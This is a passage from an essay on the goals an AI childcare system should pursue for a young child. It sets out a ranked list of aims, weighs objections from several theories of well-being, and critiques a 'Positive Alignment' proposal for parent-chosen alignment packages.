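| 1. Secure basic functionings | Food, sleep, safety, health care and people who love her | The same, though she cooks some of the meals |
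| 2. Prevent lasting distress | Comfort her, and change any routine that keeps her miserable for weeks | Notice a bad month and help her find someone to talk to |
| 3. Protect the goods of childhood | Play and other children every day | Time with friends that revision does not swallow |
| 4. Widen her real options with age | Let her practise with shoes, crayons and the swimming pool | Teach her to manage money and travel alone |
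| 5. Limit deliberate shaping of her values | Never change her tastes to make her easier to please | Show her several sides of a dispute |
| 6. Give her a growing say | The jumper and the bedtime story | Most decisions about her own life, including the carer's settings |

The order of the aims matters only when two of them conflict. Vaccination makes Ana cry, but her health ranks above avoiding a minute of tears, which are not lasting distress. Each aim also needs a modest threshold, after which the carer moves on to the next. Otherwise the carer could spend the whole day making Ana slightly safer and leave no time for play. The limit on shaping her values and the aim of giving her a growing say rank low, but they apply throughout because they are mainly rules about how the carer pursues the other aims.

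Soothing satisfies the first two aims but fails to protect play and friendship. Training fails to protect friendship, and it also fails to prevent distress if Ana is miserable for months. Play satisfies all the aims, and so would an hour of violin a day with friends at weekends, if she enjoyed it. Her parents would be free to choose that. Preparing Ben for adult choices has no point because he will not live to be nine, but the carer can still give him more to choose from this week.

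### What each theory has against it

A hedonist would object to protecting play for its own sake. If Ana really would be happier watching videos, both now and over her whole life, a carer that protects her play makes her worse off to satisfy a philosopher's list of goods. The reply is that no carer could be confident about what would make her happier over her whole life, and that children who play with others usually enjoy it. This is a good answer in practice, but it doesn't help in the rare case where Ana really would be happier watching videos.

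Desire theorists can object on behalf of the woman Training would raise, who may never exist. She would rate her upbringing at 9 and Play at 4. The target prevents the childhood she would have been most grateful for, and it puts the child's own say last. The carer can reply that the woman raised by Play would have objected just as reasonably to Training. That reply makes the choice defensible, but it doesn't show that either woman would have wanted it.

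Objective list theorists would see the limit on shaping values as the weak point. If kindness and curiosity are good for Ana, a carer should try hard to make her kind and curious, as good parents do, so it would be a mistake to forbid all deliberate influence. The limit should allow open teaching that Ana can later question, and rule out hidden influence and any influence that makes the carer's job easier. This boundary is blurred, and a three-year-old can't question much, but I know of no sharper one that still allows a carer to bring up a child.

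Defenders of the hybrid theory would point out that the target has separate checks for distress and play. The carer can easily fix this by counting play only when Ana seems to enjoy it.

Capability theorists would worry that putting health and safety first could justify constant supervision. Modest thresholds are meant to prevent this, but the target does not define them, so somebody has to decide, for example, how high a climbing frame may be. A company that fears lawsuits will tend to set a low limit.

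The objections about shaping values and about safety seem the most serious, because they concern what the carer would do every day. The others arise mainly when a child's life would go better under an extreme routine, and nobody can identify such a child at age three.

### A marketplace of upbringings

Laukkonen and colleagues, in "Positive Alignment", decline to choose between theories of flourishing. They sort the theories into four families: those based on happiness, those based on desires, those based on objective goods, and perfectionism, which holds that people flourish by exercising human capacities well. They expect the four to support one another, since virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, and achieving those goals brings satisfaction and happiness.

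Skill and happiness often reinforce each other. A girl who learns patience, for example, finishes more towers and enjoys them more. But under Training, Ana gains skill and loses happiness, so somebody has to decide which takes priority. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that when values conflict, designing an AI system becomes "an inescapable exercise in normative choice". Using the layered target means making that choice openly, though the choice may be a bad one.

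They would prefer many communities to make the choice separately. In one of their examples, a parent buys a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity and adds it to a general AI model. This arrangement would allow for differences between families, prevent any single company from deciding what childhood is like for millions of children, and let parents who disliked one package switch to another.

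The problem is that Ana's parents buy the package and only they can return it, so competition rewards sellers for what parents like, which might be silence or good marks. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that auditors should check whether a model upholds the values of its package, but a package advertised as providing long hours of violin practice would pass if it delivered them.

The two proposals fit together well on other points. Laukkonen and colleagues would count a system as successful when it helps someone finish a task and learn to do it alone, which is close to widening a child's real options. They also want long-term studies of whether an AI system builds people's abilities or makes them dependent on it. They recognise that children and adults need different things to flourish, but they do not work out what a carer should do about it.

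A layered target could supply that missing part by setting a minimum for every package on the market. Parents could still buy a package with an hour of violin a day, but not one that left a three-year-old without friends. Laukkonen and colleagues would probably resist a complete official account of the good childhood, because they think any central definition of the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. But they allow governments to define broad outcomes and license private regulators to enforce them, and a short list of minimum requirements is much less than a complete account.
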